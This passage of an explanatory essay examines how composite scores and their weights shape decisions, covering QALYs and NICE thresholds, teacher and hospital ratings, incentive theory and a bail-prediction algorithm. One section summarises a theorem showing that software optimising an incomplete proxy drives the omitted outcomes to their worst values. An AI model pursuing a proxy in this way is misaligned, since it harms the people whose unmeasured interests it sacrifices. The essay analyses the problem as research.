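| Ultra-rare disease | £300,000 |

A QALY is supposed to represent the same amount of health whoever gains it. NICE's severity weight makes a QALY count for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This adds a second value, priority for worse-off people, and doesn't make the QALY a more accurate measure of health. NICE can still express the result as a composite score.

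The threshold for ultra-rare diseases reflects health gains even less closely. NICE justifies it by the difficulty of developing medicines and collecting evidence for very small groups of patients. At the top of that range, £300,000 buys one QALY, while the same money would buy ten, at £30,000 each, for patients with more common diseases. Anyone who supports the higher threshold must therefore give weight to something besides maximising health.

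### The disability objection

Disabled people and their advocates object that their lives count for less when health is measured in QALYs. Suppose a drug costs £240,000 and adds ten years to the life of anyone who has a certain infection. A patient who is otherwise in full health gains 10 QALYs, at £24,000 each. A patient with a spinal injury and a quality score of 0.6 gains only 6, at £40,000 each, which is above the standard threshold. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the injury lowers the patient's quality of life and then also their priority for life-saving treatment.

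NICE appraises treatments for groups of patients, so it wouldn't normally compare these two people. But the same calculation applies to a drug that extends the lives of people with a disabling disease.

Most people would rather live ten years without an injury than ten years with it, and a defender of QALYs can reply that the score measures only this preference. The preference shows that curing the injury would be a benefit, but not that saving an injured person is worth less than saving someone else, since either would otherwise lose the rest of their life.

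Raising the score for the injury would reduce the injured patient's disadvantage in life-saving treatment, but it would also reduce the measured benefit of curing the injury. One reason to raise it is that many people who live with a disability rate their health higher than outsiders do. With a score of 0.8, the drug gains the injured patient 8 QALYs at £30,000 each. But an operation that cures the injury, costs £120,000 and has no effect on length of life would gain only 2 QALYs over ten years, compared with 4 under the old score, so its cost per QALY would double from £30,000 to £60,000. A score of 1 would remove the disadvantage in life-saving treatment entirely, but it would also imply that curing the injury was worth nothing.

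England now faces this trade-off nationally. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new value set for the EQ-5D. The old value set, based on interviews from 1993, deducted an extra 0.269 from any health state with at least one extreme problem. A drug that relieved a patient's only extreme problem therefore gained at least 0.269 QALYs for each year of relief.

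*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new EQ-5D-5L scores. Almost all the scores rose, and those for the most severe states rose the most. The change therefore raised the value of extra years in poor health and often lowered the value of improving health.

| Medicines | Decisions | Median change in cost per QALY |
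|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, no effect on length of life | 11 | +58.8% |

A cancer drug that cost £39,000 per QALY under the old scores would cost about £34,300 per QALY after the median change, and a migraine drug that cost £25,000 per QALY would cost about £39,700, even though both drugs work as well as before.

NICE recognises that the new scores could disadvantage people with some disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and are likely to benefit cancer patients. It doesn't expect them to affect access to medicines much, partly because the QALY gains in the third group were mostly very small. With gains that small, a modest price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. The sample in that group was also small. NICE plans to brief its committees on who might be affected,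 and it won't reopen old decisions just to apply the new scores.

NICE considers the new scores a more accurate picture of what people value today. But Biz and colleagues point out that the two value sets also differ in how researchers questioned people and analysed the answers, so some of the change may come from the methods and not from the public's preferences. The new scores can also counteract NICE's other adjustments. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that the severity weights had given relatively low priority to end-of-life treatments, some of which now look more cost-effective.

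### Legal limits and equal value

The disability objection has had more influence on the law in the United States. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prevents Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars officials negotiating Medicare drug prices from using research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

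In 2024 the federal health department issued a broader rule for organisations that receive its funding. These organisations may not deny disabled people care, or give them unequal access to it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. None of these provisions bans QALYs from research. The 2022 and 2024 provisions concern the value of added years of life, not improvements in quality of life.

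Researchers have designed alternatives that meet this concern. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American organisation that assesses drug prices, publishes results in *equal value of life years gained* alongside QALYs. This measure gives every added year the same score, about 0.85, whatever the patient's health. It counts improvements in quality of life only in the years the patient would have lived anyway. The drug for the infection gains 8.5 units for either patient on this measure, at about £28,200 per unit.

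But the measure gives the same score to a drug that adds ten years in good health and one that adds ten years in severe pain, though patients would clearly prefer the first. In 2020, Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed another measure, *health years in total*, which counts added years in full and separately adds improvements in quality of life, including those during the added years. Both measures count an added year as a gain even if the patient would find it worse than death. A health service that wants to treat disabled people equally and also respect their preferences may have to use more than one of these measures.

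### The case for a common unit

Refusing to compare treatments in a common unit also has a disadvantage. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, measuring benefits in years of life without adjusting for quality. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

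In a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, an American think tank, Tengs compared two of these measures. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from emission control to screening would save about 192 years of life and lose roughly three days of life among people exposed to the emissions. An analyst's choice of quality scores would hardly affect this comparison, because emission control cost nearly 23,000 times as much per year of life saved.

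Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham then looked at 185 measures with national data. These cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years. They converted the difference into about 60,200 more lives saved each year, and Graham called the loss "statistical murder".

The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a serious problem with the estimate. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the government had never put 79 of these into effect. Money that isn't being spent on a rule can't be moved to a hospital. Tengs said the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 rules that never took effect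 as at least partly in use. Tengs answered that companies might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily, but Heinzerling doubts that they would have paid so much without being forced to.

The figure of 60,200 lives is therefore unreliable, and the cost estimates alone don't prove that regulators were careless. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency had put into effect, often because officials also thought they cost too much. The comparison between screening and phosphorus plants still holds, because NCPA lists the emission controls at those plants as fully in use.

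Heinzerling also objects that the studies count only lives saved as a benefit. In the NCPA report, Tengs accepts that seat belts also prevent nonfatal injuries and that environmental rules protect ecosystems as well as people. QALYs could account for the injuries, but not for the benefits to ecosystems.

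## Do results on different outcomes move together, and how much do the weights matter?

The choice of weights would matter much less if professionals who did well on one outcome did well on all of them. If the hospitals with the fewest deaths also had the fewest infections and the most satisfied patients, almost any weights would rank them in the same order. The imaginary clinic's policies were designed so that results on different outcomes conflict, which might not be true of real teachers, schools and hospitals.

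Researchers usually measure how closely two metrics agree by their *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the metrics rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative number means one tends to fall as the other rises. If scores on both metrics follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.9, a professional who is above average on one metric has an 86% chance of being above average on the other. At 0.5 the chance is 67%, and at 0.15 it is 55%. Across the clinic's four policies, the correlation between any two columns is about −0.47.

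### Teachers and schools

Economists estimate a teacher's *value added*, which is how much better the teacher's pupils do than similar pupils with other teachers. *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (Jackson, 2018) estimated the value added of ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina separately for test scores and behaviour. The behaviour index combined absences, suspensions, course grades and whether the pupil moved up to tenth grade on time. According to Education Next's *Teachers’ impact on student behavior matters more for student success* (2018), the analysis covered about 533,800 pupils who took English and maths classes between 2005 and 2012.

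The correlation between teachers' effects on behaviour and their effects on test scores was only about 0.15. Among the third of teachers who improved behaviour most, 58% were above average at raising test scores, compared with nearly 40% of the third who did worst on behaviour.

Teachers' effects on behaviour also mattered much more for graduation than their effects on test scores. Having a teacher at the 85th percentile for raising test scores, rather than an average teacher, for a single class made a pupil 0.12 percentage points more likely to finish high school on time, or about one extra graduate per 1,000 pupils. For a teacher at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour, the increase was 1.46 points, or about 15 extra graduates. A school district that paid bonuses for test scores alone would miss many of the teachers who do most to keep pupils in school. Using both measures more than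 doubled the variation in teachers' long-run impact that Jackson could predict.

Backes, Cowan and colleagues made the same comparison in *How to Measure a Teacher*, using Massachusetts pupils in grades 7, 8 and 10 between 2012 and 2021. They found a correlation of 0.10, and the earlier studies they list found correlations between 0.04 and 0.21. The table shows the change in a pupil's chances, in percentage points, from having a teacher one standard deviation better than average (roughly the 84th percentile).

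| Later outcome | Teacher better at raising test scores | Teacher better at improving behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes high school | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Enrols in college | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Enrols in a four-year college | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Enrols in a selective college | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Only the larger figure in each row is clearly different from zero. Teachers who improve behaviour do more to help pupils finish school and enter college, while those who raise test scores do more to help them enter selective colleges. So a district that judged teachers only by their pupils' later success would still have to decide which kind of success mattered more. The graduation figure of 0.54 points is uncertain, though. In a stricter test, based on changes in teaching staff between year groups, the effect of behaviour value added on graduation was 0.06 points, with a margin of error too wide to confirm or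 rule out the original figure.

The behaviour index is itself a composite score, and a teacher could raise it just by grading generously. Backes and colleagues recalculated it without grades and found almost the same effect on graduation, 0.58 points. But teachers' scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.36. Dropping grades would barely affect the general conclusion about behaviour, but it would change which teachers ranked highest.

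Schools can seem good at everything because of the pupils they admit. In *School value-added models for multivariate academic and non-academic outcomes*, Prior, Goldstein and Leckie (2020) studied 45,103 pupils at 300 secondary schools in England. In the raw results, schools with higher exam scores had fewer absences (a correlation of −0.51). Adjusting for pupils' exam results, absences and exclusions in primary school weakened the correlation to −0.24, and also adjusting for family background and other characteristics weakened it to −0.12. Most of the agreement therefore came from differences in intake, so a league table of raw results would make a single number look more adequate than it is.

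*What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) looked beyond exams and attendance in Trinidad and Tobago, using school assignments that were plausibly unrelated to pupils' other advantages. A school's effect on high-stakes tests was only weakly related to its effects on arrests, dropping out, teenage motherhood and formal employment. Parents seemed to care about both kinds of effect when they ranked schools. The choices of parents with high-achieving children were more closely related to schools' effects on tests, and those of parents with low-achieving children to effects on the other outcomes, so one official ranking of these schools could not have suited both groups.

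### Hospitals

Two of the most widely used hospital metrics are the share of patients who die within 30 days and the share who are readmitted. *Relationship between hospital readmission and mortality rates* (Krumholz, Lin and Keenan, 2013) compared the two across US hospitals after adjusting for patients' risks. The correlation was 0.03 for heart attacks and 0.002 for pneumonia, so one rate was practically useless for predicting the other. For heart failure it was −0.17, so hospitals with fewer deaths tended to have slightly more readmissions. This may be partly because patients who die can't be readmitted.

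Later data on heart failure look similar. In *Relationship Between In-Hospital Adverse Events and Hospital Performance on 30-Day All-cause Mortality*, which covers 3,108 hospitals, the correlation was 0.025. About 8.1% of the hospitals were in the best quarter for both deaths and readmissions, compared with the 6.25% expected if the two were unrelated. *Inverse associations between hospital-wide readmission rates and mortality measures* found that hospitals with the most readmissions were more likely to have low death rates for heart failure, stroke and chronic lung disease, but not for heart attacks, bypass surgery or pneumonia.

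A low correlation between two metrics may mean that one of them is a poor proxy for hospital quality, so it doesn't prove that quality has several separate parts. KFF Health News' *Higher Hospital Readmissions Aren’t Linked To Fewer Deaths, Study Finds* reports that the Harvard professor Ashish Jha took this view of readmissions. He said that most measures of hospital quality tend to move together, and that the findings of Krumholz and colleagues strengthened his doubts about readmissions as a measure. A hospital that keeps very sick patients alive may readmit many of them, so a high readmission rate doesn't necessarily mean poor care.

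Some metrics agree more closely. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* compared patients' ratings of 17 Saudi hospitals with clinical results. Hospitals with better ratings tended to have fewer readmissions, shorter stays and fewer infections, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. The sample is small, and the correlations are moderate enough that a highly rated hospital could still have a high infection rate.

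Gutacker and Street (2017), in *Multidimensional performance assessment of public sector organisations using dominance criteria*, found substantial correlations among four metrics for hip replacements in England: length of stay, readmissions, waiting time and patients' own reports of their health. They argue that nobody can legitimately choose one set of weights for everyone with an interest in a hospital, so they identified the best and worst hospitals by dominance, which ranks one hospital above another only if it does better on every metric. Dominance can rank many more pairs of hospitals when the metrics are correlated. If the four metrics were unrelated, one hospital would beat the other on all of them in only one pair out of eight, leaving the other seven unranked.

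Organisations that publish overall ratings often disagree about which hospitals are good. The American Hospital Association's *National hospital rating systems share few common scores* (2015) describes Austin and colleagues' comparison of four national systems. No hospital was a high performer in all four, and of the 844 that were high performers in at least one, only 10% were high performers in any other. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared Medicare's star ratings for 2,384 hospitals with letter grades from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that focuses on safety. If five stars correspond to an A, four to a B and so on, the ratings matched for only 30% of hospitals. About 24% would have matched by chance, given how many hospitals got each rating.

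Austin and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the rating systems' different aims and measures. In Chang's terms, the systems use different covering values. A hospital can be excellent at complex surgery and poor at preventing infections, so two systems can rate it differently without either being wrong. But a patient who sees only "best hospital" on a billboard can't tell what the hospital is best at.

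### What the weights say about harm

Some composite scores use weights that are hard to defend. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) discusses an American patient-safety score that originally gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery. Its designers had weighted incidents by how common they were, without considering how much harm each one does. Frequency matters because a common problem affects more patients, but weighting by frequency alone treats an ulcer as just as bad as a broken hip. The agency responsible has since revised the score.

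Another example is the "textbook outcome" for colon cancer surgery. A patient scores 1 if everything goes well and 0 if anything goes wrong, whether that is a long stay, a complication, a readmission or death. Suppose one hospital operates on 100 patients, of whom 20 stay too long and none die. At another, 10 of 100 patients die and the rest have no problems. The first hospital scores 80% and the second 90%, so the second looks better despite the deaths.

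Barclay and colleagues suggest ranking the possible results by harm or by patients' preferences, as the win ratio does in drug trials. *Evaluation of hospital outcomes* (Lingsma, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) developed a composite of this kind from deaths, readmissions and long stays. All-or-none scoring is still common for recommended steps of care. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) found it in 48 of 145 publications that combined such steps into one score. Only 36 of the 145 explained their choice of composite.

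### How Medicare awards its stars

CMS, which runs Medicare, gives most American hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. According to Advisory Board (2026), this year's ratings use 52 measures in five groups. Mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience each have a weight of 22%, and timely and effective care has a weight of 12%. If a hospital has no measures in a group, CMS divides that group's weight among the other groups in proportion to their existing weights. A hospital with no safety measures therefore has weights of about 28% on each of the other three large groups and 15% on timely and effective care.

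Before applying the weights, CMS converts each measure into the number of standard deviations the hospital is above or below the average. It then compares hospitals that report enough measures in the same number of groups, and uses a statistical procedure to sort their scores into five clusters, one for each star rating.

Deaths and readmissions have equal weights in this system, but the weights apply to differences measured in standard deviations, not in numbers of patients. For heart failure, *Relationship Between In-Hospital Adverse Events and Hospital Performance on 30-Day All-cause Mortality* reports a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points for death rates and 2.14 for readmission rates. If these were the only measures in their groups, 1.56 extra deaths per 100 patients would lower a hospital's score as much as 2.14 extra readmissions. One death would then count the same as about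 1.4 readmissions, a ratio that hardly anyone would choose on purpose. If the standard deviation of death rates halved because hospitals became more alike, a death would count the same as 2.7 readmissions, even though CMS hadn't changed the weights. The real groups contain several measures each, so the actual ratios are different, but they depend in the same way on how much hospitals vary.

A weighted average also lets a hospital make up for poor safety with good results elsewhere. Some hospitals had earned five stars while their safety scores were in the lowest quarter. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), such hospitals can now get four stars at most, a limit that affected 15 of them this year. From 2027, every hospital in the lowest quarter for safety will lose a star unless it has only one.

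The new rule makes decent safety a condition for a top rating, which a weighted sum can't do. But it covers only hospitals with at least three safety measures, which excludes 701 of the 749 hospitals that report enough measures in exactly four groups.

### How much the ratings depend on the method

*Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2022) recalculated the 2021 star ratings of 3,339 hospitals using reasonable alternatives to CMS's method, at first changing one part of the method at a time.

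| Change to the method | Average change in rank, in percentile points | Hospitals with a different star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Give all five groups equal weight | 2.6 | 24.5% |
| Regroup measures by how closely their results agree | 6.6 | 31.9% |
| Score each measure against fixed standards instead of the average hospital | 15.4 | 55.4% |

Giving the five groups equal weights is a fairly small change, since four go from 22% to 20% and the fifth from 12% to 20%. Hospitals barely moved in the ranking, yet a quarter of them got a different number of stars, because many were close to a cut-off. A patient who saw only the stars might think those hospitals had improved or got worse.

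The last change had the largest effect, and it is partly a change of weights too. In the average hospital, patients spent a median of 151 minutes in the emergency department. CMS's method gives this hospital a score of 0 on a scale from −3 to 3. The alternative gives it 99 out of 100, because its designers assumed that waits do little harm until they are much longer. Cutting the time to 120 minutes would noticeably improve the hospital's score under CMS's method but add only one point under the alternative. Choosing between the methods requires judging how much those 31 minutes matter to patients.

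When the researchers varied all three features at once, about half of hospitals changed rating in an average simulation. Large changes were less common, and 79% of hospitals with four or five stars kept at least four. Barclay and colleagues conclude that the gap between the top two ratings and the bottom two may reflect real differences in care, but that nobody should assume this of a one-star gap.

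Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, scored 2,700 hospitals 100,000 times, each time with new random weights on 45 measures. Of these hospitals, 47.7% reached the top tenth at least once, but only 9% did so in at least half the simulations. That 9% included 207 of the 335 five-star hospitals. No hospital was in the top tenth on half of the individual measures.

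Pollock and colleagues go too far when they call the 9% reliably excellent and say these hospitals are likely to be in the top tenth whatever the weights. When 45 random weights have to add up to 1, they are usually fairly even, so almost none of the 100,000 simulations put most of the weight on deaths. A patient who cares mainly about surviving an operation might rank the hospitals very differently from any of the simulations.

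### What better statistics can fix

Barclay and colleagues say that most of the flaws they describe in composite scores can be addressed. For example, one British stroke rating gave a hospital 100 points if its median time to a clot-dissolving treatment was under 30 minutes, and 90 if it was between 30 and 40. A two-second increase in the median could therefore lower a hospital's score by ten points. The solution is to lower the score gradually, so that a median of 37 minutes earns 93.

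Chance is harder to deal with. Simulations of an earlier version of the star ratings suggested that about 30% of hospitals would change rating from one year to the next by chance alone. Between 2025 and 2026, 47% of the hospitals that CMS rated in both years changed rating, though new measures and real changes in care also contributed. Using more years of data reduces the effect of chance but makes the rating slower to reflect a hospital's improvement. A regulator can at least publish the margin of error.

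Few designers take all of these precautions. McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues (2026), in *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, reviewed 390 publications, 325 of which developed a composite measure of healthcare quality. They scored each of the 325 from 0 to 2 on how much it reported about each of ten stages of the work. The average was 1.54 for choosing the measures but only 0.74 for testing whether the results depended on chance or on the designers' choices. Some teams may have run tests that they didn't report. McDonnell and colleagues offer a checklist that includes such tests. The developers of one American score for neonatal intensive care did test theirs by weighting and combining the measures in five ways, all of which gave similar results.

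When the results differ, as they do for the star ratings, testing can reveal the problem but can't show which weights are right. NHS England gave every question in its patient-experience score the same weight because it had found "no robust, objective evidence base" for unequal weights. As Barclay and colleagues point out, there was no such evidence for equal weights either. CMS decided to put more emphasis on safety after several meetings over three years, according to its briefing (CMS, 2026), and the decision matched its wider policy on patient safety.

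This is the one flaw that isn't statistical. Better data can show how many patients get ulcers, how many break a hip and how long each group takes to recover. But to turn those facts into weights, someone still has to decide how bad pain is compared with disability or an earlier death, as they do for the QALY's quality scores.

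## What happens when an outcome is left out of the target?

A score that omits an outcome gives it a weight of zero. That may do little harm while the score only describes how a school or hospital is doing. It becomes riskier once the score is a target, because people and software then change what they do to raise it, sometimes in ways that make the omitted outcome worse.

### Paying for one task out of two

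Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a teacher who has to teach both basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school can pay a salary plus a bonus for each point on the test, and has to decide how large the bonus should be.

Suppose the teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills and t₂ hours on thinking. The test result is x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, and the teacher's pay is αx + β, where α is the bonus and β the salary. The teacher chooses the hours by weighing the pay against the effort. The bonus that creates the most value for the school and the teacher together is then

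α = (v₁ − s·v₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

where v₁ and v₂ are the values to the school of an extra hour on each task. The number s is how much time the teacher takes away from thinking for each hour that the bonus adds to basic skills. In the denominator, σ² is the variance of luck, r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, and k is how quickly extra hours become a burden. (If C is the teacher's cost of effort and subscripts stand for derivatives, s is C₁₂/C₂₂ and k is C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂.)

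Say an hour on basic skills is worth 1, an hour on thinking is worth 2, and s is 0.5. Each hour that the bonus adds to basic skills gains 1 but takes half an hour from thinking, which is also worth 1, so the school gains nothing. The best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, because luck affects only the formula's denominator. If an hour on thinking were worth 3, the formula would give a negative bonus, which is a fine for good results. But a teacher who can lower test results without effort would do so to avoid the fine, so the school should still pay no bonus.

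Teaching fractions can also make it easier to teach reasoning. In that case, s is negative, and the school should pay a larger bonus than it would if only fractions mattered.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. Any bonus then draws all of a worker's time to the measured task. In their example, a customer can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If careless work is worthless, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for speed.

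This result depends on the assumption that builders will work some hours without a bonus and divide those hours as the customer asks. If professionals did only what they were paid extra for, a fixed salary would achieve nothing. Most teachers and doctors do more than that, but nobody can say from theory alone how much more.

Another option is to split the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus, while another leads discussions on a fixed salary. Splitting the job is harder in medicine, where the same surgeon has to keep a patient alive and find out what the patient wants.

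*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports an experiment in 100 Kenyan primary schools. Half of the schools, chosen at random, could win prizes for their teachers if pupils did well in exams. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. Pupils at these schools got better results in the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not in other exams. Their teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare for exams. The prize formula also penalised schools when pupils missed the exam, so more pupils took it, but just as many dropped out of school.

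Bonuses don't always have this effect. In a large randomised trial in India, which Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman published in 2011, teachers could earn bonuses for results in maths and language. Their pupils also improved in science and social studies, which the bonuses didn't cover. Perhaps better reading helped pupils with the other subjects. An education ministry considering a bonus can't know in advance whether its schools will behave like the Kenyan or the Indian ones, so it needs to test some things the bonus doesn't cover.

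Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests making a target harder to exploit by combining several imperfect measures, keeping the exact measures secret, or choosing among them at random or after the work is done. A teacher who doesn't know which subjects will count has less reason to neglect any of them. Manheim accepts that secrecy can seem unfair to the people whose careers depend on the result. These methods also can't help with an outcome that nobody knows how to measure, such as higher-order thinking in the model.

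### A scorecard without a score

Adding more targets is an obvious remedy when a single target distorts people's work, but the financial economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that this leaves managers worse off unless someone also tells them how to trade the targets off. He was criticising the *balanced scorecard*, a management tool that Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. It reports on customers, internal processes and employees' learning as well as financial results. In *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, Kaplan (2010) quotes Jensen's complaint that it is "a scorecard which gives no score", so managers can't use it to make principled decisions.

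All four of the imaginary clinic's policies improve on current practice in every column. If the board tells a manager only to raise survival, independence and respect for wishes, the manager can adopt any of the four and report success on all three. The board would have no grounds to object even to policy D, which no set of weights would put first.

Kaplan agrees with part of this. A company that pays bonuses for performance has to use one measure or put weights on several. But he says pay is only one part of management, and compares a manager to an airline pilot. The passengers and the pilot both want to arrive safely and on time. Few people would fly with a pilot whose only dial showed a weighted average of arrival time, remaining fuel, altitude and distance from other planes, because the average could look normal while the plane ran out of fuel.

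The pilot comparison is a good argument for giving managers several numbers, but Jensen could accept that. It doesn't help with conflicting goals, because the pilot and passengers already agree on what they want. For most companies, Kaplan puts long-term shareholder value first and treats the other measures as ways of achieving it, which is close to Jensen's position. A clinic has no equivalent of shareholder value to put above survival, independence and patients' wishes, so a balanced scorecard would not settle its hardest decision, which is how to choose among them when they conflict.

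Some of Kaplan's own cases support Jensen. Operators at a chemical plant could already see thousands of readings on output and quality. Their manager then gave them a daily income statement, which expressed the plant's results in money. This helped them choose between quality and output when the two conflicted, and they went on to set records for both.

Things can also go wrong when an outcome is measured but has no consequences for managers. In the 1950s, staff at General Electric proposed judging each division on eight measures, including public responsibility, but the company never made them part of managers' incentives. Courts later convicted several of its units of fixing prices, and the managers blamed pressure for short-term profits.

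A scorecard can also omit something important. At Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, every quality measure on the scorecard improved dramatically, while the share price fell by nearly 70% in three years. Kaplan thinks the price fell partly because the scorecard didn't connect better quality with anything that would make customers buy more. A share price can fall for many other reasons, so the case is only suggestive.

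### Software with an incomplete target

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher does some unmeasured work willingly, but a program that maximises a number improves outcomes left out of that number only by accident. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how bad the results can be.

In their model, people care about L features of the world, called attributes, and are better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. Designers give a program a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The program then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

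If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the program could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute and using the resources to increase an included one, so the process would not yet have converged.

The omitted attribute's lowest value may be tolerable, in which case no disaster follows. The theorem gives two conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. First, trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile, so that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. Diminishing returns on each attribute are usually enough for this. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The program will end below any given level of utility if that attribute's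 minimum is low enough. This is true of every proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with the ones it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the program moves resources evenly, utility first rises to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Designers who checked early would have concluded that the proxy was working well. Utility stops falling there only because diversity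 and well-being can't go below zero in this version.

Leaving an outcome out of the target is more dangerous when there are more options. If survival is the only target and the clinic has only the four policies in its table, it chooses A, which also does reasonably well on the other outcomes. But a program that could design thousands of new policies might find one with 61 extra survivors, 30 *fewer* patients living independently and 50 fewer whose wishes the staff follow. It would choose this policy over A because one more patient survives.

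The theorem applies to a program that optimises its proxy completely, and it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Most software that advises professionals chooses among a few options, such as releasing or jailing a defendant, and can't change the world in the way the model assumes. The theorem is therefore a better guide to powerful systems with a lot of freedom than to a risk score used by a judge.

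Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the model remove the problem. If the program keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any increase in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. But designers often omit an attribute because they haven't thought of it, which makes it difficult to hold constant.

Alternatively, people can change the proxy as they go. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes where a small increase would currently do the most good for the resources used. Small steps then make things better, provided that the program doesn't waste resources and people update the proxy before the program has changed too much. If the program might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Combining both methods does better still and, under further assumptions about diminishing returns, leads to the best possible state.

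The updates work only if people keep tracking the attributes that the proxy omits. A clinic that stopped recording patients' wishes because they weren't part of the target wouldn't know when to change the target.

### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt to check for omitted outcomes in a real professional decision is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail in New York City. It used records of 758,027 defendants, arrested between 2008 and 2013, whom a judge had to release or keep in jail before trial. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court.

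The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final test and used most of the rest to train an algorithm that predicts failure to appear. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the algorithm predicted that 62.6% would fail to appear if released. Judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

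To compare the algorithm with judges, the researchers needed to know what jailed defendants would have done if released, which they could not observe. One of their tests avoided this problem by relying on the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a case. They took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. Stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the lenient judges did, and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by raising the share jailed by only 6.3 points.

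A more ambitious simulation let the algorithm decide every case. The researchers assumed that defendants the judges had jailed would have had the same failure rate as released defendants with similar records.

| Who decides | Defendants jailed | Defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many as the judges | 26.4% | 8.5% |
| Algorithm, with as many missing court | 15.4% | 11.3% |

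The assumption about jailed defendants could be wrong, because judges see things that the records leave out. For instance, a judge might jail young defendants with gang tattoos and release other young defendants. The researchers tried the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The algorithm still reduced failures to appear by about 14% without jailing more people, compared with 24.7% in the main simulation.

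Each version of the algorithm in this table matches the judges on one outcome and beats them on the other, so a person can prefer its results without deciding how many missed hearings are as bad as one person in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues call this a dominance argument. A city would still need to make that decision to choose between the two versions, or any version in between.

The argument works only if the table includes every outcome that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the mistake of concluding that an algorithm beats a professional because it does better on one outcome, when the professional was also trying to achieve others. They chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task. They say it would be foolish to conclude from better predictions of reoffending that an algorithm would beat judges at sentencing, where judges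 also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse.

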